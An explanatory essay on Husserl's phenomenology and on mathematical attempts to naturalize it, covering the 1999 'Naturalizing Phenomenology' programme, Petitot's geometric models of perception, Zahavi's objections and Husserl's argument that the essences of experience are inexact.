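# Mathematical models of Husserl's phenomenology: the 1999 naturalizing programme, Petitot and Yoshimi

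## Husserl's method and the terms of his descriptions

Phenomenology is the description of experience as people live it, and of the structures that any such experience must have. Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), a mathematician by training, founded it as a philosophical discipline at the start of the twentieth century. Martin Heidegger, Jean-Paul Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty built on his work or reacted against it. Husserl thought phenomenology could be a rigorous science without being mathematical, but some of his later readers disagree. The French mathematician and philosopher Jean Petitot has modelled Husserl's account of perception with geometry, and Jeff Yoshimi, a philosopher at the University of California, Merced, has modelled it with rules for how one state of experience follows another. Both start from a few of Husserl's terms, nearly all of which can be explained using the example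 of a walk around a house.

In English-language philosophy, "phenomenology" often means what an experience is like, such as the taste of coffee or the look of red. The philosopher Poellner points out that people who use the word this way tend to pay little attention to how the experience is organised, which was Husserl's subject. Organisation is also the part of experience that a mathematical model might capture.

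### From mathematics to experience

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, Husserl studied mathematics in Berlin under Leopold Kronecker and Karl Weierstrass and took his doctorate in Vienna in 1883 with a thesis on the calculus of variations, which looks for the curve or function that makes a quantity as large or as small as possible. He worked for a time as Weierstrass's assistant, then turned to philosophy after hearing the lectures of Franz Brentano, who wanted to base psychology on description. In his first book, *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891), Husserl looked for the foundations of mathematics in psychology, and the logician Gottlob Frege attacked the book for this.

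By the time of the *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), Husserl was himself attacking psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are regularities in how people happen to think. Pythagoras's theorem doesn't begin and end at certain times, as someone's thinking about it does. Two people can think of the same theorem although their thought processes differ, and if the theorem were only those processes, no one could return to it or pass it on. Husserl never gave up this distinction between a mental event and what it is about.

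Three later texts matter for the models. *Thing and Space* is a lecture course Husserl gave at Göttingen in 1907 on how people come to perceive physical objects. Yoshimi (2003) singles out the prominence of formal methods in the lectures and their use of a "pure theory of manifolds". Husserl's *Ideen zu einer reinen Phänomenologie und phänomenologischen Philosophie* (1913), usually called *Ideas I* in English, sets out his mature method. *The Crisis of European Sciences*, which grew out of lectures of 1935 and began to appear in 1936, contains his late criticism of the scientific picture of the world.

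### Suspending belief in the world

Suppose a woman is standing in front of a house. She takes for granted that the house exists, that it was there before she came and that it will be there when she leaves. Husserl calls this everyday stance the natural attitude. Scientists share it, since they too assume that the world they investigate exists.

The epoché (from a Greek word for holding back) is a deliberate suspension of that stance. The woman is as convinced as before that the house exists, but she stops making use of that conviction. She neither denies that the house exists, as a sophist might, nor doubts it, as a sceptic would. Husserl compares this to putting something in brackets, where it remains but no argument may rest on it.

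Husserl also brackets the natural sciences. The phenomenologist may not use a proposition of physics or physiology as a premise, however well established it is. Light from the wall does reach the woman's retina, but that fact doesn't belong in the description. She describes only the house just as it appears to her and her experience of its appearing. Anyone who wants to connect phenomenology with brain science therefore has to justify the description without relying on brain science before comparing it with the brain. Otherwise the comparison only finds what someone has already put into the description.

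### The terms, on a walk around a house

**Intentionality** is the directedness of experience at something. When the woman sees the house, her experience is of the house, and a proper description of the experience has to mention it. This would be true even if she were hallucinating, because the hallucination would still be of a house. Intentionality is therefore a feature of the experience itself and does not come from an outside cause.

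As she begins to walk, the front wall narrows, a corner comes towards her and a side wall comes into view. Each of these partial appearances is an **adumbration** (*Abschattung*). Husserl's own example in *Ideas I* is a table, but his description also applies to the house. The house stays the same while her perception of it changes from moment to moment. If she shuts her eyes and opens them again, she has a new perception of the same house. Its individual properties also stay the same while their appearances change. The white wall looks bluish in shadow and yellow in the sun, but she sees one white wall throughout. Husserl concludes that each property of a thing has its own system of adumbrations.

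For Husserl, an adumbration is an experience, and experiences are not in space. An adumbration of a house is therefore neither a thin slice of the house nor a flat image of it, and the appearance of a triangular gable is not itself a triangle.

While she looks at the front of the house, she also takes it to have a back. She does not infer this. Expecting further sides is part of seeing a house rather than a painted board. The appearances she implicitly expects make up the **horizon** of what she sees now. The horizon is vague, but within limits. She may have no idea how many windows the back has, yet she expects a wall of some colour and shape. Husserl describes this vagueness as something that further experience can fill in, in a style set in advance. Horizons also extend beyond the object. Sitting in a room, Husserl is dimly aware of the unseen part behind him, the veranda, the garden and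 the children in the arbour.

When the woman reaches the back and finds a wall with windows, her expectation meets with **fulfilment**, because she now sees what she had only meant. If she opens the back door and finds solid stone behind it, she undergoes **frustration**. The stone door example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where it illustrates that only someone who was anticipating something can be surprised. Fulfilment is never complete, since by the time she sees the back she has lost sight of the front. Frustration "sediments", in Husserl's vocabulary, into background knowledge, so the next time she expects what surprised her before. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the example of a walk around an oak tree.

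This experience unfolds over time, which Husserl thought was the hardest part of the subject. As she passes the corner, the side wall is present in what he calls the primal impression. She still has the front wall in **retention**, as just past, and the rest of the side wall in **protention**, as about to come. Neither is a separate act, whereas recalling the walk that evening would be an act of its own, with its own retentions and protentions. Each phase of experience retains the phase before it, together with whatever that phase was retaining, so at the back of the house she retains the side as what followed the front. Husserl's usual example is a melody, which a listener without retention would hear only as single notes.

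The side wall might come into view because the woman is walking, or because the house is a film set on a turntable and someone is rotating it. Her eyes could receive much the same input in both cases, but the cases differ in **kinaesthesis**, the felt course of her own eye, head and body movements. Kinaesthesis makes her expectations conditional: if she goes this way, that side will appear. Husserl summarizes his theory of perception in the title of one chapter of *Thing and Space*, "The Thing as Unity in the Kinaesthetically Motivated Manifold of Appearances".

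**Hyletic data** (from the Greek for matter) are the sensory material of the experience, which the perceiver cannot alter by wishing. Interpreters disagree about whether these data are part of the experience itself. In *Ideas I* (1913), Husserl counts sensations of colour and shape among the real components of a perception, and says that an act of interpretation "animates" them so that they present a coloured, shaped thing. Albarracin and colleagues, following the Husserl scholar Dagfinn Føllesdal, hold that the data limit what a person can experience at a given moment but are not literally parts of the experience. Husserl's wording in *Ideas I* favours the first reading. A modeller has to choose between placing sensory data inside the conscious state and treating them as a constraint on it.

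The last term, **constitution**, covers the whole process by which changing experiences come to present one lasting house. Petitot (2004), in *Géométrie et vision dans Ding und Raum de Husserl*, says that the process of perceiving contains only a succession of experiences, ordered in time, and no objects, so the problem is to explain how anyone comes to see a house. He also lists the layers that Husserl distinguishes in the result: the thing as a unity in the flow of adumbrations, then its spatial shape, then the shape filled in with colour and texture (which Husserl calls the "phantom" of the thing), and on top of these its causal properties, such as bearing the weight of a roof. Physics studies the causal layer, while the phenomenology of perception studies the sensory layer beneath it.

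On most readings, constituting the house does not mean making it. Husserl called himself an idealist, and scholars still argue over what he meant, but he explicitly denied that a material thing is an experience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

### From one walk to every possible walk

So far this could be one woman's report that she saw a green door, then a drainpipe, and was surprised by a conservatory. It would be true or false only of her experience that afternoon. Husserl wanted general claims, such as that nobody can see a house from all sides at once. He called these **eidetic laws**, from *eidos*, the Greek word for form or essence.

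Husserl looks for the essential features of an experience by varying examples in imagination. Starting from the experience of seeing a house, one can imagine the house painted red, made of glass or shrunk to the size of a shoebox, or imagine a viewer with better eyes or a different kind of body. Most features can change while the example remains a case of seeing a thing in space, but the thing always appears from somewhere, with more of it left to see. Whatever stays the same through every variation belongs to the essence of that kind of experience. Imagined cases count as much as real ones, so no survey of actual experiences could establish the law that things in space always appear this way, but one coherent imagined exception would refute it.

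Husserl makes very strong claims for results of this sort. He says that spatial things can appear only through adumbrations to any possible perceiver, not just to humans, and that no god could change this any more than a god could change the fact that 1 + 2 = 3. He also gives an argument for this, beyond the failure to imagine an exception. Suppose a divine mind perceived the house whole, without any appearances in between. The house would then be a component of that mind's experience. But the house is spatial and experiences are not, so the supposition contradicts itself.

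The method seems more vulnerable when an eidetic law has no argument like that to support it. People can mistake the limits of their own imagination for limits on what is possible. *Is it worth a strong defence of Husserl's Method of Free Variation?* takes from Jacques Derrida the more far-reaching objection that the person doing the varying is an existing being with a history, so it is unclear where essences untouched by that history would come from. The models inherit this weakness, because putting a false law into equations does not make it true.

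Still, it is the laws that invite mathematics, and a little notation shows why. Let *p* stand for any standpoint around the house and *a*(*p*) for how the house looks from there. A report lists *a*(*p*) for the few standpoints on one actual walk. A law says something about every function *a* that could be the appearance of a house at all, for example that no single *a*(*p*) includes all the sides, or that neighbouring standpoints give appearances that pass continuously into one another. The subject of the law is a space of possibilities, with neighbourhoods and paths in it. Husserl describes it in just such words. He writes of continuous manifolds of appearance that run on from any given perception in infinitely many directions, each under a fixed rule. (He also denied that the essences of experience are exact in the way that those of geometry are.)

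### Why Husserl opposed naturalism

Husserl called his mature method transcendental, a word he took from Immanuel Kant. A transcendental inquiry is an inquiry into what makes it possible for anything to appear as an object. In the example of the house, the phenomenologist investigates what the woman's experience must be like for one house to appear to her, and leaves questions about bricks and retinas to other fields. Husserl writes that phenomenology is no more a part of psychology than geometry is a part of natural science.

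Husserl's opposition to naturalism follows from this. The house and the woman's brain are both objects in the world. Her consciousness belongs to the world too, as the mental life of a human being, but it is also what the house and the brain appear to. A science that treats consciousness only as an object misses this second role, which every science relies on, because a scientist can study only what appears to someone in some way. In the *Crisis*, Husserl writes of a "blindness to the transcendental". He was not hostile to science itself. When natural science really is speaking, he says in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "we listen gladly and as disciples".

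The argument counts only against treating consciousness as nothing more than a natural object. It leaves open the possibility that the structures Husserl found in experience have counterparts in nature, and the later models depend on that possibility. Petitot, who helped to edit the 1999 volume *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, pursues a naturalistic phenomenology while admitting that it can look like a paradox, because Husserl constantly denounced every attempt to naturalize conscious experience.

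## The 1999 programme: mathematics as the link between experience and nature

Petitot responded to the paradox by arguing that Husserl's reasons against naturalization were out of date. He made the case with Jean-Michel Roy, a philosopher at Bordeaux; Bernard Pachoud of the Université de Picardie; and Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist working in Paris. They proposed that mathematics could link Husserl's descriptions to natural science, because an experience and a brain process can have the same mathematical structure. Their collection, *Naturalizing Phenomenology* (1999), contains twenty-one chapters on the project, including several by people who doubted it.

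### From Thom's mathematics to the Bordeaux congress

The mathematical idea is older than the group. Petitot dates his first link between *Ideas I* and the work of René Thom to the mid-1970s. Thom, a French mathematician, had published *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*, a theory of how stable forms arise, in 1972. If an underlying process determines the state of a system at each place, and conditions change smoothly from place to place, then the state mostly changes smoothly too. But at some places the current state stops being stable and the system jumps to a different one. These places form boundaries that divide the space into regions. Sarti explains in *Morphology, Neurogeometry, Semiotics* (2024) that Thom and Petitot thought of a growing embryo in this way, with uniform tissue splitting into layers, which split again until there are organs.

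Petitot extended the idea from embryos to meaning. He treated a set of contrasting terms as a space divided by boundaries, where each term is defined by the boundaries around it. Thom's theory dealt with the kind of forms that Husserl had thought too vague for mathematics, so it was natural to try applying it to *Ideas I*. Petitot also notes that the philosophers Kevin Mulligan, Barry Smith and Peter Simons were reviving Husserl in parallel. Smith later wrote a chapter for the book.

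In Paris, Petitot helped to organise a group called "Phénoménologie et Cognition". In his foreword to Sarti's volume, the neurophysiologist Alain Berthoz recalls that about twenty of the group's members produced the 1999 book. The philosopher Jean-Luc Petit regards a congress in Bordeaux on 19–21 October 1995 as the official launch of the project. *Naturalizing Husserlian Phenomenology along a Leibnizian Pathway* (Petit 2014) is a participant's account of the project, and some grievance is still evident in it.

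At the congress Petit drew a vertical wavy line on a transparency. He listed brain processes on one side and, opposite each, the structure of experience that he took to be "the same thing under another name". He suggested, for example, that mirror neurons, which Giacomo Rizzolatti's team had recently identified, might be what empathy is in the brain. The future editors adopted the wavy line as their shorthand for the whole problem of naturalization, but in their introduction they dismissed Petit's approach as drawing a parallel without examining it.

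Petit still holds that each pair is one thing. But he concedes that the dualism between the two sides, even if it is only one of vocabulary, is probably insurmountable without a common language. The editors believed they had found that language.

### The argument of "Beyond the Gap"

The four editors set out their case in the book's long introduction, "Beyond the Gap". It runs roughly as follows.

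1. Cognitive scientists explain what goes on in a mind without explaining how things appear to the person whose mind it is.
2. Husserl and his followers have described how things appear, with more discipline than ordinary introspection.
3. Cognitive scientists can use these descriptions only after naturalizing them, which means making the properties they mention continuous with those that natural science accepts.
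4. Nobody can naturalize a description without first putting it in mathematical form.
5. Mathematicians can now capture even the vague forms that Husserl thought were beyond them.
6. A mathematical structure is not tied to any one level, so a structure found in experience may also turn up in the brain.

The recommended route therefore has three steps: describe the experience, build a mathematical model of the description, and find a neural process that realises the model.

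The gap in the title is the explanatory gap, a term the philosopher Joseph Levine introduced in 1983 for the lack of any account of why a given brain process should come with a given experience. A vision scientist may know which cells in the woman's cortex respond to the edge of the front wall and still not know why she sees a house with a back to it. Zahavi's *Phenomenology and the project of naturalization* (2004) reports the editors' view that cognitive scientists look inside the black box of the mind, which behaviourists had refused to do. They can explain what happens inside the box, but not what happens *for* the box. On this view, cognitive science is "a theory of the mind without being a theory of consciousness".

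Lutz (2004), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on the book and Varela's work, points out that people sometimes equate this gap with the "hard problem", the metaphysical question of whether experience could be derived from physical nature at all. The two are worth distinguishing, because scientists might connect the two vocabularies well enough to move from statements about neurons to statements about appearances and still not know why there are any appearances.

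Other philosophers had already asked scientists to take experience seriously. Owen Flanagan, for example, wanted neuroscience, psychology and phenomenology to constrain one another, but by "phenomenology" he meant reports of what an experience is like. The editors wanted Husserl's analyses of time, the body and intentionality, partly because they thought these agreed surprisingly often with the findings of cognitive science. At minimum, they required that a naturalized phenomenology not commit anyone to dualism, the view that mind and matter are two separate kinds of thing. Zahavi thinks this requirement is too weak, since many phenomenologists reject both dualism and naturalism.

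Coggle's *Beyond the Gap*, an anonymous reader's outline of the introduction, lists the ways of naturalizing a description that the editors discuss. On the "as if" strategy, scientists use descriptions of experience to predict behaviour without assuming the descriptions are true of anything. A reductionist tries to derive the concepts and propositions of one theory from those of another. Under mutual constraint, which Varela favoured, findings about experience rule out some accounts of the brain, and vice versa. A "bridge locus" is a particular neural structure where brain activity and percept supposedly correspond. "Generative passages" require a level of description abstract enough to cover both neurobiological and phenomenological data, and the outline suggests using dynamical models for this.

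This last approach would naturally attract a mathematician. The "as if" strategy removes the gap only by no longer treating experience as something to explain. A bridge locus would show where brain and experience meet, but not why activity there should go with the sight of a house, so it leaves Petit's wavy line in place. A reduction would show why, if anyone could carry one out, but "the house appears from the front" cannot be derived from statements about firing rates, because the two have no terms in common, though a mathematical description might provide them.

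Everything else in the programme depends on the premise that mathematics is a condition of naturalization. Descriptions of experience, the editors write, "can only be naturalized" if "they can be mathematized". Husserl had denied that they could be mathematized, because he took the essences of experience to be inexact. The editors reply that he mistook the limits of the mathematics of his time for permanent ones. They point to morphodynamics, the family of models that Petitot developed from Thom's work, and to theories of self-organization.

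Petitot's chapter in the book follows the three steps in order, as Seron (2006) describes in *Phénoménologie naturalisée*. Petitot starts from an eidetic law, that a visible quality such as colour always fills some extent of space. Since the quality depends on the extent, he argues, geometry can describe both, and the verbal law becomes a geometrical one. Petitot calls this conversion the key to naturalization. He then looks for processes that could realise the geometry, both outside the perceiver, in physical theories of how matter organises itself, and inside, in neural networks, whether natural or artificial. Seron remarks that this treatment suits sight best and becomes complicated with memory and language.

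### How much of the book is mathematical

Of the four editors, only Petitot wrote for the part of the book on mathematics. Roy's chapter, "Saving Intentional Phenomena", is about intentionality, representation and symbols. Pachoud's, "The Teleological Dimension of Perceptual and Motor Intentionality", is about how perceiving and moving are directed at goals. Husserl's idea of fulfilment already involves something like this, since a woman who walks round a house to see the back is trying to see what she has so far only meant. A model could treat the goal as an attractor, a state towards which the perceiver moves from nearby starting points. But both chapters are philosophical essays without mathematical models. They are in Part One, under "Intentionality" and "Movement" respectively. Varela's chapter is also in Part One, under "Temporality". He relates the felt width of the present to the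 time that groups of neurons need to synchronise, and he uses dynamical ideas, as does the philosopher Tim van Gelder in the preceding chapter.

Part Two, "Mathematics in Phenomenology", has five chapters. Three are grouped under the heading "Formal Models": Petitot's, one by Barry Smith on truth and the visual field, and one by Roberto Casati on formal structures in the experience of motion. The other two are about how phenomenology and mathematics are related. One of them, by Dagfinn Føllesdal, compares Husserl with the logician Kurt Gödel, who believed that mathematical objects exist independently of us. In a Japanese review of the book, Makoto Kureha (呉羽, 2007) explains that mathematics has its own part because the editors regarded formalization as the key to naturalization. Yet only a handful of the 1999 chapters used formalization, mostly on perception, motion and time.

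Part Three is about the limits of naturalization. Under "Skeptical Attitudes" it includes chapters by Jean-Michel Salanskis, Maria Villela-Petit and Renaud Barbaras. Salanskis writes on the continuum in Husserl and Villela-Petit on the transcendental theory of knowledge, so the doubts concern both the mathematics and the philosophy. Some routes to naturalization in the book hardly need mathematics. According to Seron, for example, David Woodruff Smith wants to widen the concept of nature until it includes intentionality and appearance. *Naturalizing Phenomenology* (Pace Giannotta and Pisano, 2023), a journal introduction with the same title as the book, points out that the book's editors openly said they did not all share one view of what naturalizing phenomenology meant.

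### From a shared structure to a natural process

If the editors' premise about mathematics is true, a description can be naturalized only if it can be put into mathematical form. It doesn't follow that putting a description into mathematical form naturalizes it, or even brings it any closer to being naturalized. People use mathematics to describe prime numbers, chess positions and committee voting rules, and nobody takes these to be natural processes for that reason.

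So the work has to come from the third step, where the modeller finds the same structure in the brain. Consider what a shared structure shows in a simpler case. A weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with friction *c*, obeys the equation

*m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0*

where *x* is the distance of the weight from rest, *x′* its speed and *x″* its acceleration. In an electrical circuit with inductance *L*, resistance *R* and capacitance *C*, the charge *q* obeys

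*L q″ + R q′ + q/C = 0.*

These are the same equation with different letters, so anyone who has solved one has solved the other, and engineers take advantage of this. But the charge is not a weight, and the spring does not explain the circuit. Suppose a model fits both the way the look of the house changes as the woman walks and the activity of her visual cortex. The modeller has then found a structure that the experience and the cortex share. To conclude that her experience *is* a natural process, the modeller needs a further, non-mathematical premise, such as that neural activity with this structure is the experience or brings it about.

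Still, a match can be evidence for an identity. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell calculated that electromagnetic waves should travel at about the speed that others had measured for light, and he correctly concluded that light was such a wave. Unlike the match between the spring and the circuit, this one depended on two values for a speed, one calculated and one measured, that could easily have differed. A defender of the programme could hope to find a feature of experience that follows from the structure of the cortex and that a careful description of the experience might contradict. Without such a test, a modeller who can choose both the description and the neural process has too much freedom to make them agree.

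In their chapter of the book, Evan Thompson, Alva Noë and Luiz Pessoa discuss perceptual completion, as when people see an unbroken surface across the blind spot of the eye, where there are no receptors. Kureha reports that they criticise the assumption that some set of neurons must be active in a pattern that corresponds to the completed surface, though they also defend the view that the brain does some filling in. They base their case for neural filling-in on experimental results, not on that assumption. A modeller therefore has to establish the correspondence between percept and neurons case by case, and can't assume it just because the mathematics is neat.

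Seron's complaint is about the inference itself. For Husserl, he points out, "mathematical" and "natural" belong to separate classifications. One sorts sciences by their method, as descriptive or exact. The other sorts objects by the region of being they belong to, and natural objects are those in space and time that obey natural causality. The two cross each other:

| | Descriptive science | Exact science |
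|---|---|---|
| **Things in space and time** | Botany, geography | Galilean physics |
| **Experiences** | Husserl's phenomenology | A possible "mathesis of experiences" |

Making phenomenology mathematical moves it from left to right along the bottom row, but not up to the top row. Husserl left open whether anything could go in the bottom right-hand box. Botany is also a problem for the editors, because Husserl counts it as a descriptive science of nature. If he is right about botany, mathematics is neither sufficient nor necessary for naturalization.

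Seron suggests that Varela and Petitot use "naturalize" mainly in a sense that concerns method, meaning that phenomenologists should work as reliably and rigorously as physicists do. Husserl mostly objected to the claim that consciousness is one more natural object, so on this reading the programme is closer to him than it looks. This seems to me a fair reading of the first two steps, but it can't be the whole of Petitot's position. He says that a naturalized phenomenology must be a natural science that treats appearing itself as a natural process, which is a claim about what experience is.

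Causation raises another difficulty, which the editors acknowledge is particularly hard. In Seron's example, seeing a black cloud leads a person to expect rain, and warmth leads snow to melt, but it is doubtful that "leads to" means the same in both cases. Anxiety may come from remembering something terrible or from a brain tumour. Husserl calls the relation between the memory and the anxiety "motivation" and distinguishes it from natural causality. Because a mathematical rule that takes one state to the next can describe either relation, it is useful as a common language but cannot show that motivation is a kind of causation.

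### Zahavi's objection and the replies

Zahavi, a Danish philosopher and prominent Husserl scholar, calls the issue of mathematical reconstruction "a red herring". He doesn't see why a mathematical account of experience should help with the hard problem. Even if it did, he says, it would not naturalize phenomenology, because Husserl's opposition to naturalism never rested mainly on mathematics. The editors mention in passing that Husserl had philosophical motives, but discuss only those they call scientific.

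The transcendental question of how anything can appear as an object at all gets lost. Zahavi adds that consciousness as part of the world and consciousness as what the world appears to are two ways in which a single subject can think of itself, and do not require a second, ghostly subject. He also quotes Husserl's point that the mathematician treats mathematical objects as already given, and that no skill in differentiating and integrating will help explain how a subject comes to have valid knowledge of objects.

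The editors had already offered an answer of sorts. Besides transcendental phenomenology, Husserl recognised a phenomenological psychology, which describes the same structures of experience but stays within the natural attitude. He thought the two were parallel, so that a change of attitude would lead from one to the other. If so, the editors say, we should be able to separate the scientific content of Husserl's descriptions from his philosophical interpretation of them. Zahavi grants that naturalization then looks more promising, but says that the result can be called "phenomenology" only by equivocation. He also doubts that it would close the explanatory gap.

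How much the loss of the transcendental question matters depends on what one wants. Someone modelling the walk around the house needs Husserl's account of how appearances are connected, and that account is the same in both versions. If the models are good as psychology, the loss does them no harm. But the editors also wanted to close the gap between experience and nature, and to do so with Husserl's authority. Here I think Zahavi's objection succeeds, because a model of the structure of appearing does not explain how appearing is possible, and the editors give no argument that it does.

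Varela had a different reply. When Zahavi asked him about the project at a meeting in Paris in 2000, he said that the book was meant to have a companion volume, titled *Phenomenologizing Natural Science*. Varela died in 2001. Zahavi found this plan most revealing, because he had argued that naturalizing transcendental phenomenology would make sense only if it also changed the concept of nature. He saw hints of such a change in the book's introduction, where the editors say that physics itself deals with phenomena and not with a reality independent of every observer. Varela's reply is attractive, but it makes the project depend on a new conception of nature instead of on mathematics, and somebody would have to work that conception out.

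Petitot and Barry Smith have attempted part of it. According to Pace Giannotta and Pisano, their proposals would enlarge nature so that sensory qualities such as colour are objective properties of external things. This would help with the missing premise, since a geometry of coloured surfaces would already be about nature. Pace Giannotta and Pisano add that an orthodox phenomenologist would find the idea controversial.

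In the same journal issue as Zahavi's paper, Thompson defends Varela against a related charge from two other contributors, Tim Bayne and Morten Overgaard, that giving experience its autonomy contradicts wanting to explain it causally. Thompson answers, in Lutz's summary, that Varela never tried to solve the hard problem on its own terms, because he thought the opposition of "mental" and "physical" was part of the trouble. Varela's neurophenomenology, an allied method in which trained subjects' reports and brain recordings guide each other, would then be a way to investigate how living beings come to have experience. That may be the best defence of Varela, but it does little for the argument from mathematics, because if the opposition itself is the mistake, a mathematical bridge between the two sides would not address it.

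Kureha later judged the book groundbreaking but uneven, and was not persuaded that it had bridged the gap. By 2014 Petit was describing neurophenomenology as a short-lived project that people had once hotly discussed. He now looked to the concept of coherence for a language common to phenomenology and neuroscience. Husserl says that a person takes something to be real when her experiences of it agree with one another, and neuroscientists find that distant groups of neurons sometimes oscillate in step. In a 1999 experiment by Varela's team, people looked at high-contrast pictures that are recognisable as faces when upright but look like random shapes upside down. The brain's fast rhythms were about equally strong either way, but synchrony between regions rose when people saw a face. Petit takes this synchrony as the nearest analogue in the brain to Husserl's agreement of experience. But the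 analogy has the same weakness that Petit himself finds in talk of brains "communicating", since one word can be applied to both cases without explaining either.

Pace Giannotta and Pisano wrote in 2023 that "the bet is still open". They no longer expect one definitive version of naturalized phenomenology and prefer to try the idea on particular cases, such as sleep, depression and dementia. Two of the contributors they introduce disagree about the issue Zahavi raised. Edoardo Fugali accepts exchange with the sciences for phenomenological psychology but holds that transcendental phenomenology resists it. Sebastian Vörös, who is sympathetic to Varela, sees mathematization as part of the obstacle. He would drop the word "naturalization" altogether because he thinks it brings with it a conception of nature as mathematical and mechanical.

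Petitot went on building models, and his work on vision has produced results in linking description to neurons. Sarti, who worked with him for twenty-five years, compares two early models of Gaetano Kanizsa's figures, in which people see the edges of a triangle that isn't drawn. Sarti built one with James Sethian at Berkeley. It reconstructed the triangle as a surface of least area in a geometry derived from the image. Sarti calls it "just phenomenological" because it reproduced what people see but didn't explain how the brain does it. Petitot's model completed the missing edges with the right curvature, using a geometry he took from the connections between neurons in the primary visual cortex.

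## Husserl's case against a mathematical phenomenology and the replies

Petitot's model of Kanizsa's triangle gives each missing edge an exact curvature at every point. A person looking at the figure sees an edge that bends a little and can't describe it much more precisely, however long they look. Husserl thought this gap between what a geometer defines and what a person sees was permanent. He argued for this in a few pages of *Ideas I*, and his readers still disagree about how much the argument rules out.

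Husserl had to ask whether phenomenology could be mathematical because, like geometry, it studies what is possible and proceeds by varying imagined examples. He remarks that geometers work far more in imagination than with drawings, since they can reshape an imagined figure as they like. In 1913 mathematics was also the only successful science of essences. He worried that newcomers would therefore expect a "mathematics of phenomena", see the attempt fail at once, and give up on phenomenology.

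### Geometers' circles and botanists' leaves

A botanist looks at leaves, describes them and sorts them. A geometer doesn't collect triangles in this way. Geometry has a few basic concepts, such as point, surface and angle, and a few axioms about them, and from these the geometer deduces every possible shape in space, including shapes that nobody can picture. Husserl calls a domain that allows this a **definite manifold**. In such a domain, a finite number of concepts and axioms settle everything by logic alone. If *A* stands for the axioms and *S* for any sentence that uses only their concepts, then

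*A* ⊢ *S* or *A* ⊢ not-*S*

where ⊢ means "logically implies". "True" and "follows from the axioms" then come to the same thing. Husserl had worked with this idea since the early 1890s. He notes how close it is to the axiom of completeness that David Hilbert introduced for arithmetic, and he grumbles in a footnote that parts of his work had found their way into print without his name.

Husserl then asks whether the stream of consciousness is also a definite manifold, so that phenomenology could become a "geometry" of experiences. This would require exact concepts, and he denies that anyone can make a concept exact just by deciding to. The axioms must fit what people can directly see, so the essences they see must be exact, and whether they are depends on the subject matter.

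Husserl's examples of inexact concepts include words for the shapes of leaves, such as "jagged", "notched" and "lens-shaped", which he says are "essentially and not accidentally" inexact. He calls what they express **morphological essences**. A botanist needs vague words because the shapes of leaves shade into one another. "Circle", by contrast, is an exact concept. Nobody has seen an exact circle. People get the concept by thinking of rounder and rounder things and passing to a limit that none of them reaches. This passage to the limit is **idealization**, and its products are **exact essences**.

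A little geometry shows why Husserl thought that idealization would falsify a word like "lens-shaped". Take the overlap of two discs of radius *R* whose centres are a distance *d* apart. Its thickness divided by its width is

*r* = √((2*R* − *d*) / (2*R* + *d*)).

When *d* is 0 the overlap is a full disc and *r* is 1. As *d* grows towards 2*R*, the overlap shrinks to a sliver and *r* falls towards 0. Somewhere in between it is lens-shaped, but the formula doesn't determine where that begins. A geometer could stipulate that a lens has *r* below 0.7. That concept would be exact, but it would differ from the botanist's, since two seeds with ratios of 0.699 and 0.701 look alike and only one would count as a lens.

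Husserl says that experiences are even more fluid. Someone may imagine a house clearly and then dimly, from one side and then another, and no exact concept could capture any part of this. More general kinds of experience, such as perception, memory, empathy and willing, are steadier, so phenomenologists can form strict concepts of them and distinguish them firmly. But he warns against confusing firmness with exactness, because a kind can be quite distinct from similar kinds even though its instances vary continuously.

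Husserl therefore excludes deductive theories from phenomenology. A phenomenologist may draw an inference or follow up an analogy, but only to find out where to look. The connection it suggests becomes a phenomenological result only when someone has seen it in the experience itself.

### The warning in the *Crisis*

More than twenty years later, in the *Crisis*, Husserl wrote about what happens when idealization succeeds. His main example is Galileo, who adopted Euclid's exact shapes and treated the physical world as if it were made of them. Shapes and motions could be idealized directly, but colours, sounds and warmth could not because, Husserl says, they have no geometry of their own. Physicists idealized them indirectly, by pairing each quality with something that has a measurable shape or motion, such as the pitch of a note with the frequency of a vibrating string.

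Husserl accepts this as a method, which yields predictions that nobody could make by looking. He thinks people go wrong when they forget that they put the exactness in. They then take the formulas for the real world, and the world they live in for a mere appearance of it. He compares the formulas to a garment of ideas that people mistake for the thing it covers. He calls the world as people live in it before any science the **lifeworld**, and argues that geometry itself grew out of practical activities there, such as measuring land. Algebra made it easier to forget where the exactness came from, since people can manipulate symbols correctly without thinking about what they stand for.

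A researcher could make the same mistake when modelling experience. After years of working with a model in which the visual field is a plane with a colour at each point, they might conclude that visual experience consists of coloured points, although nobody has ever seen a point. But the warning in the *Crisis* is about how to interpret an existing model, and a modeller who remembers which parts are idealizations can accept it fully.

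The remark about colours seems too strong. By the 1930s colour scientists had built a three-dimensional space of colours from experiments in which people adjusted lights until two patches looked the same. (This too involved idealization, because they averaged many imprecise matches. "Looks the same" also isn't transitive, which causes trouble for Yoshimi's map from brain states to conscious states.) Modern physicists may also be less committed to exactness than Husserl's Galileo was. In *Of exact and inexact essences in modern physical science*, Kerszberg (1992) argues from Einstein's theory of relativity that modern conceptions of space, time and matter tend to make inexactness a primary quality of the world. If that is right, Husserl's contrast between inexact experience and exact nature needs revising. This helps a modeller less than one might hope, though, because physicists state even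 a theory of inexact quantities in exact equations.

### What the argument supports

These passages can seem to support any of three claims:

- phenomenology is not a branch of mathematics;
- nobody can derive its results from axioms;
- nobody can model its descriptions mathematically.

A science can use mathematical models without being a branch of mathematics. Meteorologists, for example, rely on such models to make forecasts, but they don't deduce the weather from axioms.

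Husserl's argument is strongest against the idea that phenomenology is a branch of mathematics. A mathematician may accept a theorem because it follows from the axioms, even if nobody can picture it, but a phenomenologist who deduced something about perception would still have to check it against perception, however much mathematics they used.

The case against axioms is fairly good, but it has a gap. The fluidity of single experiences explains why there can be no axioms about them, but not why the strict general concepts Husserl allows, such as perception and memory, couldn't appear in a small set of axioms from which some further laws would follow. Logicians such as Kit Fine have given axioms for Husserl's theory of parts and wholes. Husserl could reply that this theory is about objects of any kind and so belongs to formal ontology. He could also say that a few axioms with a few consequences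 fall well short of a definite manifold, whose axioms leave no question about it open.

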